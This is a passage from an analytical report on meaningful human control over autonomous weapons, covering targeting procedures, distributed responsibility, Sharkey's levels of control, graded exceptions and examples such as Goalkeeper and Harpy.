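Most controls before an attack specify little or nothing about individual targets. The mandate, for example, contains no details about using weapons. After launch, the weapon itself can be controlled only through a link for in-flight corrections, which most weapons lack. A Dutch commander's control over an attack therefore depends mainly on earlier decisions, and on how closely the targeting process connects those decisions to what is happening on the ground.

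NATO divides that process into six phases:

1. The commander sets out the intent, the objectives and guidance for the staff.
2. The staff develop targets. They look for people, places or equipment whose loss would serve the objectives, and check that the law allows an attack on each.
3. Analysts work out which capabilities could produce the desired effect, and with what risk to civilians.
4. The commander decides which targets to attack and assigns forces to them.
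5. The units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. The staff assess the results, and the cycle begins again.

Staff assemble most of the knowledge about a target in the first four phases, before a pilot or drone operator is assigned the mission. This works best in deliberate targeting, where they have time to study the target and schedule the attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for this, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. It follows largely the same steps but leaves less time for careful analysis.

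AI may take over more of this work. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this need not contradict the chapter's predictions.

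### The F-16 pilot who cannot see the target

Ekelhof's earlier ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows a routine air strike from briefing to damage report. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to set coordinates using satellite signals. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain.

The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended weapons, an estimate of the harm to civilians and the weather forecast. The expected harm is low as long as the forces follow the precautions that the planners have chosen. The pilot then goes through six steps:

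1. Find: the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. The coordinates are already in the computer, so this is mostly navigation.
2. Fix: aircrews would normally use their sensors to confirm the target's identity. In this weather the pilot typically can't do so visually, and relies on the aircraft, the bomb's guidance and the checks at headquarters.
3. Track: the compound doesn't move, so there is little to do.
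4. Target: this is the step for considering the law, harm to civilians and danger to friendly forces. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already done that work. The pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's course, angle and speed at impact. Since the risk to civilians is low, headquarters may let the pilot strike without asking again.
5. Engage: the computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then guides itself.
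6. Assess: the pilot reports on the strike, but others may have to gather more information to find out what the bomb did.

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the law. Ekelhof saw a case both for and against saying that the pilot has meaningful control. The pilot presses a switch when a computer suggests it, which resembles pressing the "fire" button that Article 36 refuses to count as control. But the pilot also expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target.

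She suggested that this may be the wrong question, and asked instead how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. Her answer was "distributed control", which many people, and sometimes machines, exercise at different phases of the process. There may be no single moment at which someone makes the ultimate decision. The people who approve a target, for example, haven't yet considered which weapon to use. In the article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she concluded that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role, but she thought the idea could still help to set a threshold for acceptable behaviour.

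Ekelhof's research included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, courses on targeting, and observation of exercises and war games. This is good evidence of how militaries divide the work, but much weaker evidence that the division works well, because practitioners' accounts of a vetting procedure don't show how many wrong targets get through it. The strike is also an easy case, with a fixed military target, low risk and plenty of time to prepare. Ekelhof notes that on a dynamic mission the pilot may not even know what type of target it is.

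This strike also differs from one by an autonomous weapon in what people know about the target. The pilot knows little about the compound, but the planners know a lot. They picked it, and the bomb will go there unless it malfunctions. When an autonomous weapon searches an area for a type of vehicle, nobody at any level knows which vehicle it will hit. The F-16 case shows that one person can know the target while another presses the switch, but not that people keep control when none of them knows the target.

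### Why a distant decision can count as control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that does not depend on how close someone is to the weapon. It has two conditions. "Tracking" requires that a system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "Tracing" requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes and disputes these conditions.

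The account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. A mechanism can meet this test long after someone has set it up.

The bombing of the compound can serve as a test, if the "system" includes the whole organisation as well as the bomb. Suppose an analyst learns that families have taken shelter there. The staff can cancel the mission before take-off, and someone can radio the pilot during the flight, but the news makes no difference once the bomb is falling. The operation therefore tracks this reason not to attack until the pilot releases the bomb. For tracing, an investigator would look for someone who understood what the compound was and why attacking it was acceptable, most likely the commander who approved the attack. The pilot's ignorance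 doesn't matter much for either tracking or tracing.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to morally relevant changes around them. They did not conclude that planning is enough for these weapons.

Wood thinks this asks too much of a machine. He gives the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F (22°C) when a visiting colleague needs a warmer room because of a medical condition. The thermostat can't respond to this reason, but its owner still controls it and is at fault if they forget to turn it up. Wood argues that the same is true of a more advanced thermostat that learns from sensors and adjusts itself in ways its owner can't easily follow. International law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons either, because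 people make the decisions and weapons only carry out processes.

Wood adds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it negligently, even though they don't control where each bullet lands. This example seems to support his opponents, because Article 36 asks for control over attacks, and the people below care where the bullets land. Wood answers that if such a shooter lacks meaningful control, so does anyone whose shot the wind pushes off course. But a trained shooter can estimate the wind and allow for it, while someone who fires blindly doesn't know who is below. Wood is right that a weapon needn't understand moral reasons, but the organisation that uses it must still be able to respond to them, and it loses that ability at launch if nobody can contact the weapon.

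### Can planning replace supervision?

The Dutch government took the idea of distant control furthest, arguing that commanders exercise meaningful human control in a "wider loop" that includes planning an attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this is far too permissive. They wrote their report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign on the issue. In it, they accept that planning may help somewhat if the planners know that a target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. Planning helps little in dynamic targeting, because nobody can vet a target before it has appeared.

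Amoroso and Tamburrini also object to leaving a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians. A state has a duty of care towards those civilians, which it can fulfil only if its agents can influence what happens. The problem is worse for loitering weapons, since the conditions that justified a launch may change while the weapon is still searching. The ICRC made a similar criticism in 2019, writing that the wider loop does not adequately capture the human control that IHL requires.

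Defenders of distributed control can reply that dynamic targeting takes planning too. Ekelhof points out that both kinds of targeting need a great deal of preparation and follow the same strategy, law and rules of engagement. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection. A crew learns from general preparation what they may attack, but someone still has to judge whether the vehicle that has just appeared is such a target and who is standing next to it. In today's dynamic missions, people make that judgement quickly, but if an autonomous weapon matches the vehicle to a target instead, nobody judges that vehicle.

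In a more ambitious reply, Wood argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can supervise or call back, as long as they know its weaknesses and limit its area, duration and targets accordingly. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farms, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it extends its user's intentions in this way. In his view, requiring someone to directly control each attack would be a disguised ban on autonomous weapons and would also outlaw many missile defences.

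Wood's argument assumes that the users act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field. He also writes that responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time, and that precautions will probably have to increase with the time since launch. These conditions would be hard to meet with a weapon that circles over a town for hours, so Wood and his critics agree about more cases than it first appears.

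Amoroso and Tamburrini still disagree with Wood about soldiers who stop fighting. Suppose an autonomous weapon is searching for tanks in an empty desert. Limiting the area protects civilians, but the crew of one tank may be wounded or trying to surrender, which the planners couldn't have known, and the law would then forbid attacking them. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve attacks on crewed vehicles even in such places, partly so that someone can check for this. Wood could answer that an artillery shell can't accept a surrender either. That's a fair point about a weapon that strikes soon after launch, but it's weaker for one that searches for an hour, because the crew has far more time to surrender.

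A planned attack can also turn into an open-ended search without anyone deciding that it should. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, so it is unclear whether the swarm may now look for the tanks one by one, or who would answer for an unlawful strike if it did. If the drones can't contact the commander after launch, the commander has to decide beforehand what they should do if the tanks have scattered, and the safest instruction is to abandon the attack.

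### Who answers when everyone contributed?

Distributing control also distributes responsibility, sometimes so thinly that nobody can fairly be held to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the same worry about autonomous weapons, though not under that name. The commander, the people who oversee the operation, the manufacturer, the programmers and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon could each say that their role was limited and that they could not have predicted what it did. If none of them had the guilty state of mind that criminal law requires, an act that would otherwise be a war crime might lead to no conviction.

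This can happen without an autonomous weapon. If the F-16's bomb killed families in the compound, the pilot could say that headquarters had approved the target. The commander could point to the legal advice, the lawyer to the intelligence file, and the analyst to a source who had been reliable until then. One of them may have been careless, in which case good records should show who. Each may have made a small mistake that wouldn't justify punishment by itself. Or they may all have acted reasonably, and the deaths were an accident. Dividing control among several people makes it harder to tell which of these happened.

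Kwik proposed addressing the accountability gap by giving one person, the "Deployer", the necessary knowledge and power. But in Ekelhof's account, analysts know about the compound, weapons specialists know about the bomb, and the pilot controls its release. Even if the organisation's members together know everything they need to, there may be nobody who fits Kwik's description. The organisation may also fail the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to properly understand the act.

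Involving many people can improve control, but only if they check each other's work. If three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten and work independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If the second and third trust the first, the rate stays at one in ten, even though three people approve each target. The F-16 pilot is in a similar position to the second and third reviewers, because on a cloudy night the pilot can add almost no independent information.

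Militaries have ways to keep responsibility from being lost. Dutch forces send a report to the public prosecutor after every use of a weapon, so someone outside the chain of command can question those involved while they still remember what happened. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to act with care and within the law of war. But if everyone has the same general duty, an investigator may still find that each person carried out their small part reasonably.

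Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also holds commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command". But the obligations it lists there concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the choice of targets.

A stricter arrangement would name one officer for each attack. That officer would have to know what the weapon will treat as a target and how current the information about the area is, and would need the authority to cancel the attack. Other people could still do most of the work, as they did for the F-16. Article 36's demand for legal judgement at the most local level lends some support to this arrangement, but the person nearest the weapon may be a pilot above the clouds, so the best-placed officer might well be at headquarters.

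## Which features of a situation change the control that is needed?

The officer responsible for an attack needs to find out more in some places than in others. A crew firing a ship's gun at missiles over the open sea needs to know little about bystanders, but the operators of a robot patrolling a market street with a machine gun need to know a great deal, and what they knew ten minutes ago may no longer be true. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, points out that international humanitarian law doesn't explicitly specify any type or degree of human intervention. People must be able to intervene enough to meet their obligations in each operation.

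### Three kinds of control measure

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sets out what this could mean in practice. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of an attack, so the report requires the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the particular place where it is used, and to exercise judgement over the specific attack. Three kinds of measure help users meet these requirements.

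**Limits on the weapon's parameters** restrict what it can attack, where, for how long and with how large an explosion. They include fail-safe mechanisms, which make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. These limits help make up for the user not knowing which object will trigger an attack. If the weapon reacts only to tanks, in one valley, for 20 minutes, the user doesn't have to know which tank it will hit. The limits work badly when legally protected people or objects also fit the target description. A sensor can match heat, weight, speed or shape, but a person's legal protection depends on what that person is doing. A sensor that detects tanks by their shape would still match a tank whose crew is surrendering.

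**Limits on the environment** are meant to keep civilians away from the weapon, to make up for its inability to tell a civilian from a fighter. At sea and in the air, forces can declare and enforce an exclusion zone. On land, they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings. Forces already take such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. Keeping civilians away is rarely possible in a town, and even in an empty area the users still have to make the legal judgements themselves.

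**Human–machine interaction during use** means that someone watches the weapon and can step in. That person can respond to events nobody could foresee at launch, such as a bus turning onto the road. But the delay between a command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, an enemy can jam the link, and the operator's attention fades during a long watch.

Because these measures fail under different conditions, forces can use one to compensate for another. A weapon that an enemy may cut off from its operators needs a narrower list of targets and a fail-safe, while one used where nobody can keep civilians out needs closer supervision. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC had experts work through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with different targets, sensors and communication links. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single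 combination of measures was likely to fit every case. Their conclusion rests on expert judgement about fictional cases, and tests with real crews might show that some combinations work less well than expected.

The project still produced some general guidance. Weapons for use against people probably need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender or a civilian can start fighting at any moment. Weapons for use against objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other two kinds of measure give enough certainty. Like critics of the Dutch "wider loop", Boulanin and colleagues don't accept that decisions at earlier stages can replace control at the point of use.

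They also note that the surroundings affect both how much control is necessary and which kinds are feasible. Jamming, for example, makes supervision impossible but doesn't make anyone on the ground safer, so it isn't a reason to accept less control overall. If other measures can't make up for the lost supervision, the commander shouldn't launch the weapon.

### Deciding early or deciding late

Parameters and exclusion zones are mostly forms of prior control, while supervision is real-time control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between them. A commander who decides the day before can consult a lawyer, compare alternatives and change their mind, but knows less about what the area will look like when the weapon arrives. An operator who decides during the attack can have all the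 current information, if it gets through, but may have no time to think about it.

They advise making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. Military orders already work like this. A commander plans the mission, a briefing officer adds detail, and the soldiers adapt the plan to what they find, so each later order refines or redirects an earlier one.

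An early decision can also leave too much open. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before it left the ship. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, so the decision to lay it doesn't settle which ship it will hit. An uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has to interpret what "threat" means. The researchers see no sharp boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has in a given case.

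According to van Diggelen and colleagues, militaries want autonomous systems for at least three reasons: the radio link may be too poor for remote control, events may move too fast for a person, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. Real-time control is also hardest under these conditions. Forces will therefore be most tempted to rely on early decisions in situations where they can't correct them later.

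### An invented calculation: how long does an empty area stay empty?

An example with invented figures shows how quickly an early decision can go out of date. Suppose that a reconnaissance flight finds no civilians in an area just before a commander launches a weapon. Civilians then enter at random, at an average rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour. The chance that nobody has entered is exp(−0.1 × area × hours), with the area in square kilometres.

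| Area | After half an hour | After six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 95% | 55% |
| 10 km² | 61% | 0.2% |

If an autonomous weapon operates over a small area for half an hour, it is fairly unlikely that anyone will arrive in that time. Over six hours, the chance that no one arrives is only slightly better than even, and if the area is also larger, someone will almost certainly arrive.

Only the product of area and time matters in this formula. A commander who wants to be 95% sure that nobody has entered can allow about half a square-kilometre-hour, such as 1 km² for half an hour or 10 km² for three minutes. A limit on only the area or only the duration is therefore a poor guide to the risk. The result fits Article 36's inference that a larger area or a longer duration means less control.

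By the same calculation, if someone checks the 1 km² area every half hour, the chance that a civilian has entered since the last check never rises above 5%, even in the sixth hour. These checks only help if the person making them can call off the weapon.

The model overstates the risk in two ways. It ignores people leaving the area, although someone who walked through at noon is in no danger at four, and it treats the whole area alike, although a shepherd 900 metres from a small explosion would probably be unharmed. Other simplifications understate the risk. Civilians often travel in groups and at certain times, for example on market days, and nearby fighting can drive hundreds of them into an area that had been empty for weeks. The model also assumes that the reconnaissance flight missed nobody and that someone knows the rate of entry, which is doubtful in a war, and it leaves out soldiers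 who surrender.

It also can't determine how high the chance has to be. That depends on the rules of proportionality and precautions, which don't forbid every attack that may harm civilians. A 5% chance that a civilian is nearby could be acceptable for an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire, but unacceptable for one on an empty truck.

### Four weapons compared

The Goalkeeper gun and the Harpy in this comparison are real weapons. The drone and the ground robot are simplified types, and their entries are assumptions about typical use.

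| | Goalkeeper against incoming missiles | Harpy searching for radars | Drone that loses its radio link | Armed ground robot in a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Missiles | Radars that are transmitting | One object that an operator chose on video | People |
| Civilians | Seldom close, if the ship keeps traffic away | May enter at any time during the search | Depends on what surrounds the target | Nearly always close |
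| Time to judge each target | A few seconds | Hours, if anyone is watching | Minutes before the link fails, none afterwards | Seconds to minutes |
| Area | Close to the ship | Wide | The last stretch of the flight | A few streets |
| Duration | Seconds per attack | Up to nine hours | Seconds | Hours or days |
| Communications | The crew is on board | The weapon can attack without a link | Lost | Unreliable among buildings |

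Goalkeeper is a Dutch-built gun that protects ships. It automatically detects and tracks targets, opens fire and checks whether it has destroyed them, according to Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract*. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS*, an unofficial source, reports that the gun takes 5.5 seconds from detecting a sea-skimming missile travelling at twice the speed of sound to destroying it. The gun starts to hit the missile when it is 1,500 metres away and finishes when it is 300 metres away. At about 680 metres per second, the missile covers the 1,200 metres between those points in less than two seconds.

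Nobody can deliberate about a target in that time. The crew mainly controls the gun by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and which part of the sky the gun covers, and by checking whether other ships and aircraft are out of the way. Boulanin and colleagues use a similar case, a ship facing many missiles, and say that stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to compensate for what the supervisor can't do.

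Speed is only part of the case for letting the Goalkeeper gun fire automatically at missiles. A missile also has no crew who could surrender, and few civilian objects fly at a warship at twice the speed of sound. But Goalkeeper can also fire at aircraft, which carry people. A slow aircraft may turn out to be an airliner or a friendly helicopter, and it gives the ship's crew more time. The same gun on the same ship may therefore need a person's approval to fire at a slow aircraft but not at a fast missile.

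**Harpy** is an Israeli loitering weapon that attacks enemy radars. The Harpy NG version can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, and its operators don't have to intervene after switching it on (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*). Saxon (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision is to launch it and that nobody judges the individual target. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told him that a person is always in the loop when its weapons acquire targets, and that the loitering mode doesn't exist in current systems. But Saxon found the company's promotional material describing Harpies that loitered for many hours, then detected and attacked radars autonomously.

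If Saxon is right, Harpy's users rely on one strong limit, the narrow type of target. Few civilians own anything that transmits like an air-defence radar. But a radar beside a block of flats emits the same signal as one on a bare hill, and the weapon can't detect the flats. The area and duration add to the risk to civilians. At the invented rate of entry, the chance that nobody has entered 10 km² after nine hours is about 1 in 8,000.

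Harpy and Goalkeeper both attack without a human decision on each target. Goalkeeper defends against supersonic missiles, which no crew could judge in time. During Harpy's nine-hour search, a person would often have time to look at the target radar's surroundings, if the weapon had a camera and a link that the enemy couldn't jam. The case for letting Harpy attack unsupervised therefore depends mostly on the difficulty of communicating with it, and its users could also respond to that difficulty by having it search a smaller area for less time.

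When **a drone loses its link** to the operator, what the software does next determines whether a person or the software chooses the target. Suppose an operator sees an armoured vehicle on the video feed, selects it, and loses the signal ten seconds before impact. If the drone keeps following that vehicle, a person has chosen the target, using information that is ten seconds old at impact. This differs little from firing a guided missile. If the drone loses sight of the vehicle and picks something else that resembles it, the software has chosen the target. Without the video feed, the operator cannot tell which of these has happened.

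Leaving the final choice to software can be deadly, as it was in the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The enemy can also choose when an operator loses control, by switching on a jammer. Boulanin and colleagues say users must plan for this. A sensible plan would be for the drone to continue only towards the object the operator selected, and otherwise to abort or crash in a safe place.

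**The armed ground robot** combines nearly every feature that calls for more control. It faces people, whose status can change in a moment, and civilians live all around it. Walls and tunnels interrupt the radio signal. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are firing from the roof of a small apartment building, and the soldiers don't know whether families are inside. They can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The principles of distinction and proportionality give little guidance on which to choose, and small differences, such as a child's voice, could change the answer.

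A commander could hardly settle such a case the day before. Unlike soldiers, a robot can withdraw or wait without risking lives on its own side, unless troops depend on it for protection. It can hold fire if its link fails. Operators would also need help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robot crews, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. By this formula, a single robot with a single gun would need three people.

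Across the four cases, the control needed depends mostly on the type of target and the presence of civilians, while a shortage of time affects how much control people can exercise. A ground robot that met an attacker at close range might have as little time to respond as Goalkeeper, but its operators couldn't justify automatic fire by saying that it was on the open sea or that its target had no crew.

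### Sharkey's five levels

Lawyers and diplomats can't run a workshop for every weapon, so several scholars have tried to turn such comparisons into rules. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, divided human control into five levels. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted them from research on how people supervise machines:

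1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person deliberates about each target, which takes time and freedom from distraction. A ranked list is risky because people tend to choose whatever is at the top. He rejects levels 3, 4 and 5 for all weapons.

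Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The fast way suits cycling or tennis, but it suppresses doubt, invents causes and ignores missing information. An operator who glances at people loading rakes onto a truck may see them loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look like an enemy until someone notices the wolf hunting his goats. He argues that asking people only to approve or veto a machine's choice encourages this fast thinking, and that a short deadline makes it worse. At level 4, the attack also goes ahead if the person is unsure, which he considers contrary to the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

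Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that researchers dispute whether human thinking divides so neatly into two kinds. But Sharkey's conclusion depends only on the more modest claim that careful judgement takes time and that people judge worse when they rush.

Sharkey therefore sets the same conditions for every attack. The commander or operator should fully understand the situation in the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active part, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly.

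### One rule for every weapon?

The best argument for a uniform rule is that forces judge a situation to be safe early on, and that judgement can go out of date. Suppose forces reduce supervision because a desert is empty. If refugees then cross it, nobody is watching who could notice that the reason for reducing supervision no longer holds. A rule that always requires a person to look at the target doesn't depend on anyone having classified the desert correctly. People are also as prone to hasty thinking at sea as in a city, so an operator needs similar conditions to judge well in both places.

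Under Sharkey's conditions, a navy would have to give up Goalkeeper's automatic fire even over an empty sea, because no crew can deliberate about a supersonic missile. Sailors might die as a result, without any civilian being safer. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar objection to strict uniform rules. Such rules could ban Phalanx, a US naval gun similar to Goalkeeper, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, although nobody had disputed that these systems were lawful when their crews used them to defend against incoming missiles and shells.

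A uniform rule can also be too weak. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the Dutch wider loop as one such rule. A rule that a supervisor must always be able to override the weapon may be another. It may be enough for a system that defends against rockets, but as offensive weapons get faster, supervisors could end up nominally overseeing decisions they can't follow.

### A strict default with exceptions

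Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a solution in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) and refined it two years later. They keep three roles for people in every attack. A person has to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, remain accountable for what the weapon does, and make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The level of control needed to fill these roles can vary.

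Their default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, in the form of "if–then" rules. The "if" part covers three things:

- **What** the weapon is for: attack or defence, planned or newly discovered targets, people or objects.
- **Where** it operates, and above all whether civilians or friendly forces are present.
- **How** it works, including whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm.

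The "then" part gives the level of control that the law would require. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects, and does so in sufficiently orderly surroundings, then a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it.

| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person selects the target | Ideal | Default |
| 2. A person chooses from a list | Acceptable with real deliberation | Default |
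| 3. A person approves the software's choice | Unacceptable | Possible for planned attacks, and for attacks on people or crewed targets where there are no civilians |
| 4. A person can veto | Unacceptable | Possible for purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects |
| 5. No human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless limits on area and time are so tight that a person has in effect made the decision |

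Level 3 can be enough for planned attacks because people have already chosen the target, and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. In a desert or on the high seas, the operator's main task at level 3 is to notice a surrender. A weapon that loiters, learns or swarms needs control closer to levels 1 and 2, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

Applied to the four cases, the proposal would allow Goalkeeper to fire at missiles under supervision, but not at crewed aircraft. A Harpy that searched a wide area for hours and attacked by itself would be at level 5, which the proposal rules out. The drone would meet the default while it followed the object its operator had chosen, but would move to level 5 if it chose another. The ground robot would stay at level 1 or 2 because of the people around it.

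The exceptions have become narrower. In 2019, level 4 was allowed for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". By 2021, those weapons also had to fire only at objects, which would exclude an automatic sentry gun that shoots at intruders.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also test their proposal on Brimstone, a British missile. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator has drawn on the map. It can't loiter and will be wasted if it finds no target, so the operator must be fairly sure that there is one in the box. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but wouldn't make it an exception, because the missile still chooses the target. An early version had only this autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a change that let a person select the target with a laser.

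Graded rules seem better than a uniform one, because they allow defences like Goalkeeper without giving a weapon over a town the same freedom. They also fit the modest reading of situation-dependence, since the three roles stay fixed and only how they are fulfilled changes. But the proposal's levels leave out how much time and information the person has, a weakness the NATO team also found in older scales of automation. An operator at level 3 who can study a target for 20 minutes may have more control than one at level 2 who has ten seconds to choose from a list. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculations, weapons at levels 2 and 3 are in effect autonomous weapons that pass for remote-controlled ones.

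At level 4, Sharkey's operator has "restricted time to veto", while Amoroso and Tamburrini's operator supervises the weapon and can override it, with no mention of time. They describe their changes to Sharkey's levels as slight, but this one removes the feature he objected to most. An exception that left out time could therefore allow supervision that is too rushed to work. A better exception would specify the minimum time for a decision, as well as the largest area and the longest duration. For Goalkeeper, where the minimum time would be close to zero, it would have to state which limits compensate for the lack of time.

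### Writing the limits down beforehand

Car engineers already set such limits in advance. They specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can drive itself, which they call its "operational design domain". A human driver is responsible outside that domain. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose a "moral operational design domain", which also covers what the system ought to do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but injuring people is outside its moral domain.

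They propose that designers first find out which values are at stake and for whom, for instance through interviews and workshops, and use this to state the domain explicitly. Designers would then build in ways to keep the system inside that domain. For example, geofencing confines a machine to an area on a digital map, and envelope protection stops a pilot from giving commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits.

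Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the idea is harder to apply to weapons. Harpy can attack a radar on a hospital roof, but that attack would normally be outside any acceptable moral domain. The weapon can't detect a hospital, so its software can't apply the moral limit directly. Planners have to convert the limit into something the software can use, such as a forbidden circle on its map. That circle won't protect a field clinic that doctors set up somewhere else overnight. The first step is also harder for weapons than for cars, since planners can hardly hold a workshop with civilians in an enemy town.

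Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral boundaries will remain blurred, because people disagree about values and engineers can't measure all of them. They therefore want people to decide when a system should depart from its domain, and whether to use it at all. If nobody can contact a weapon after launch, people have to make both decisions before launching it.

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people can't intervene in what an autonomous system does. It is similar to an "advance care directive", in which patients state which treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. People may be unable to intervene because a system acts too fast to follow, as automatic defences against cyberattacks do, or because it acts too slowly for anyone to stay alert, as when an uncrewed submarine crosses an ocean at a few knots.

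Her solution is to change the speed. Before the mission, a commander works through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They slow down the fast operations and speed up the slow ones until a person can consider each decision. From this they write the directive, which would cover, among other things:

- what the system can do, and the terrain and weather in which it works;
- the missions that it may carry out, and the legal obligations that apply;
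- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which of its functions;
- safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged machine;
- the records that it must keep.

During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive. When it regains contact, it sends the commander a record of what it did.

A signed directive would help with the problem of many hands, because investigators could see who had authorised what. It would also give the commander time for the slow thinking that Sharkey wants. But it can't make the information newer. An instruction to abort if civilians appear is useless if the weapon's sensors don't recognise civilians, and no team will think of every scenario. Devitt herself quotes the old military warning that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

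The medical comparison is also limited because patients decide about risks to their own bodies, while a commander decides about risks to other people. Devitt expects a directive to reflect its commander's attitude to risk, and gives the example of a small drone that might be worth losing for good intelligence about the enemy. That seems reasonable for the loss of a drone, but the protection of civilians in a given town from a given weapon shouldn't depend on how cautious the commander is.

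Devitt sets no specific legal or ethical limits on a directive and leaves its contents to each state. A directive therefore needs outside rules about what it may authorise. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, for example, no commander could authorise a Harpy to search a wide area and attack unsupervised for nine hours, however many simulations were used to prepare the directive.

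## How are tasks divided and reassigned within a human–machine team?

A directive written before a mission sets out what a machine may do while nobody can reach it. When they are in contact, people and machines can pass tasks back and forth. Engineers used to fix the division beforehand, according to *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review of research on robots that work alongside people. They gave people the work that needed judgement or creativity, and robots the repetitive, precise or dangerous work. Newer methods reassign tasks as the state of the people and robots changes. A military team that reassigns tasks during a mission needs to know which ones people must keep.

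### People decide, machines carry out

Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research institute TNO, propose that people must make all the moral decisions, although a machine may carry out one that people have already made. The division of other tasks may change whenever circumstances demand it. They call a decision moral if it affects human values, which include privacy, safety and freedom as well as life. Choosing not to act, or passing the choice to someone else, can also be a moral decision.

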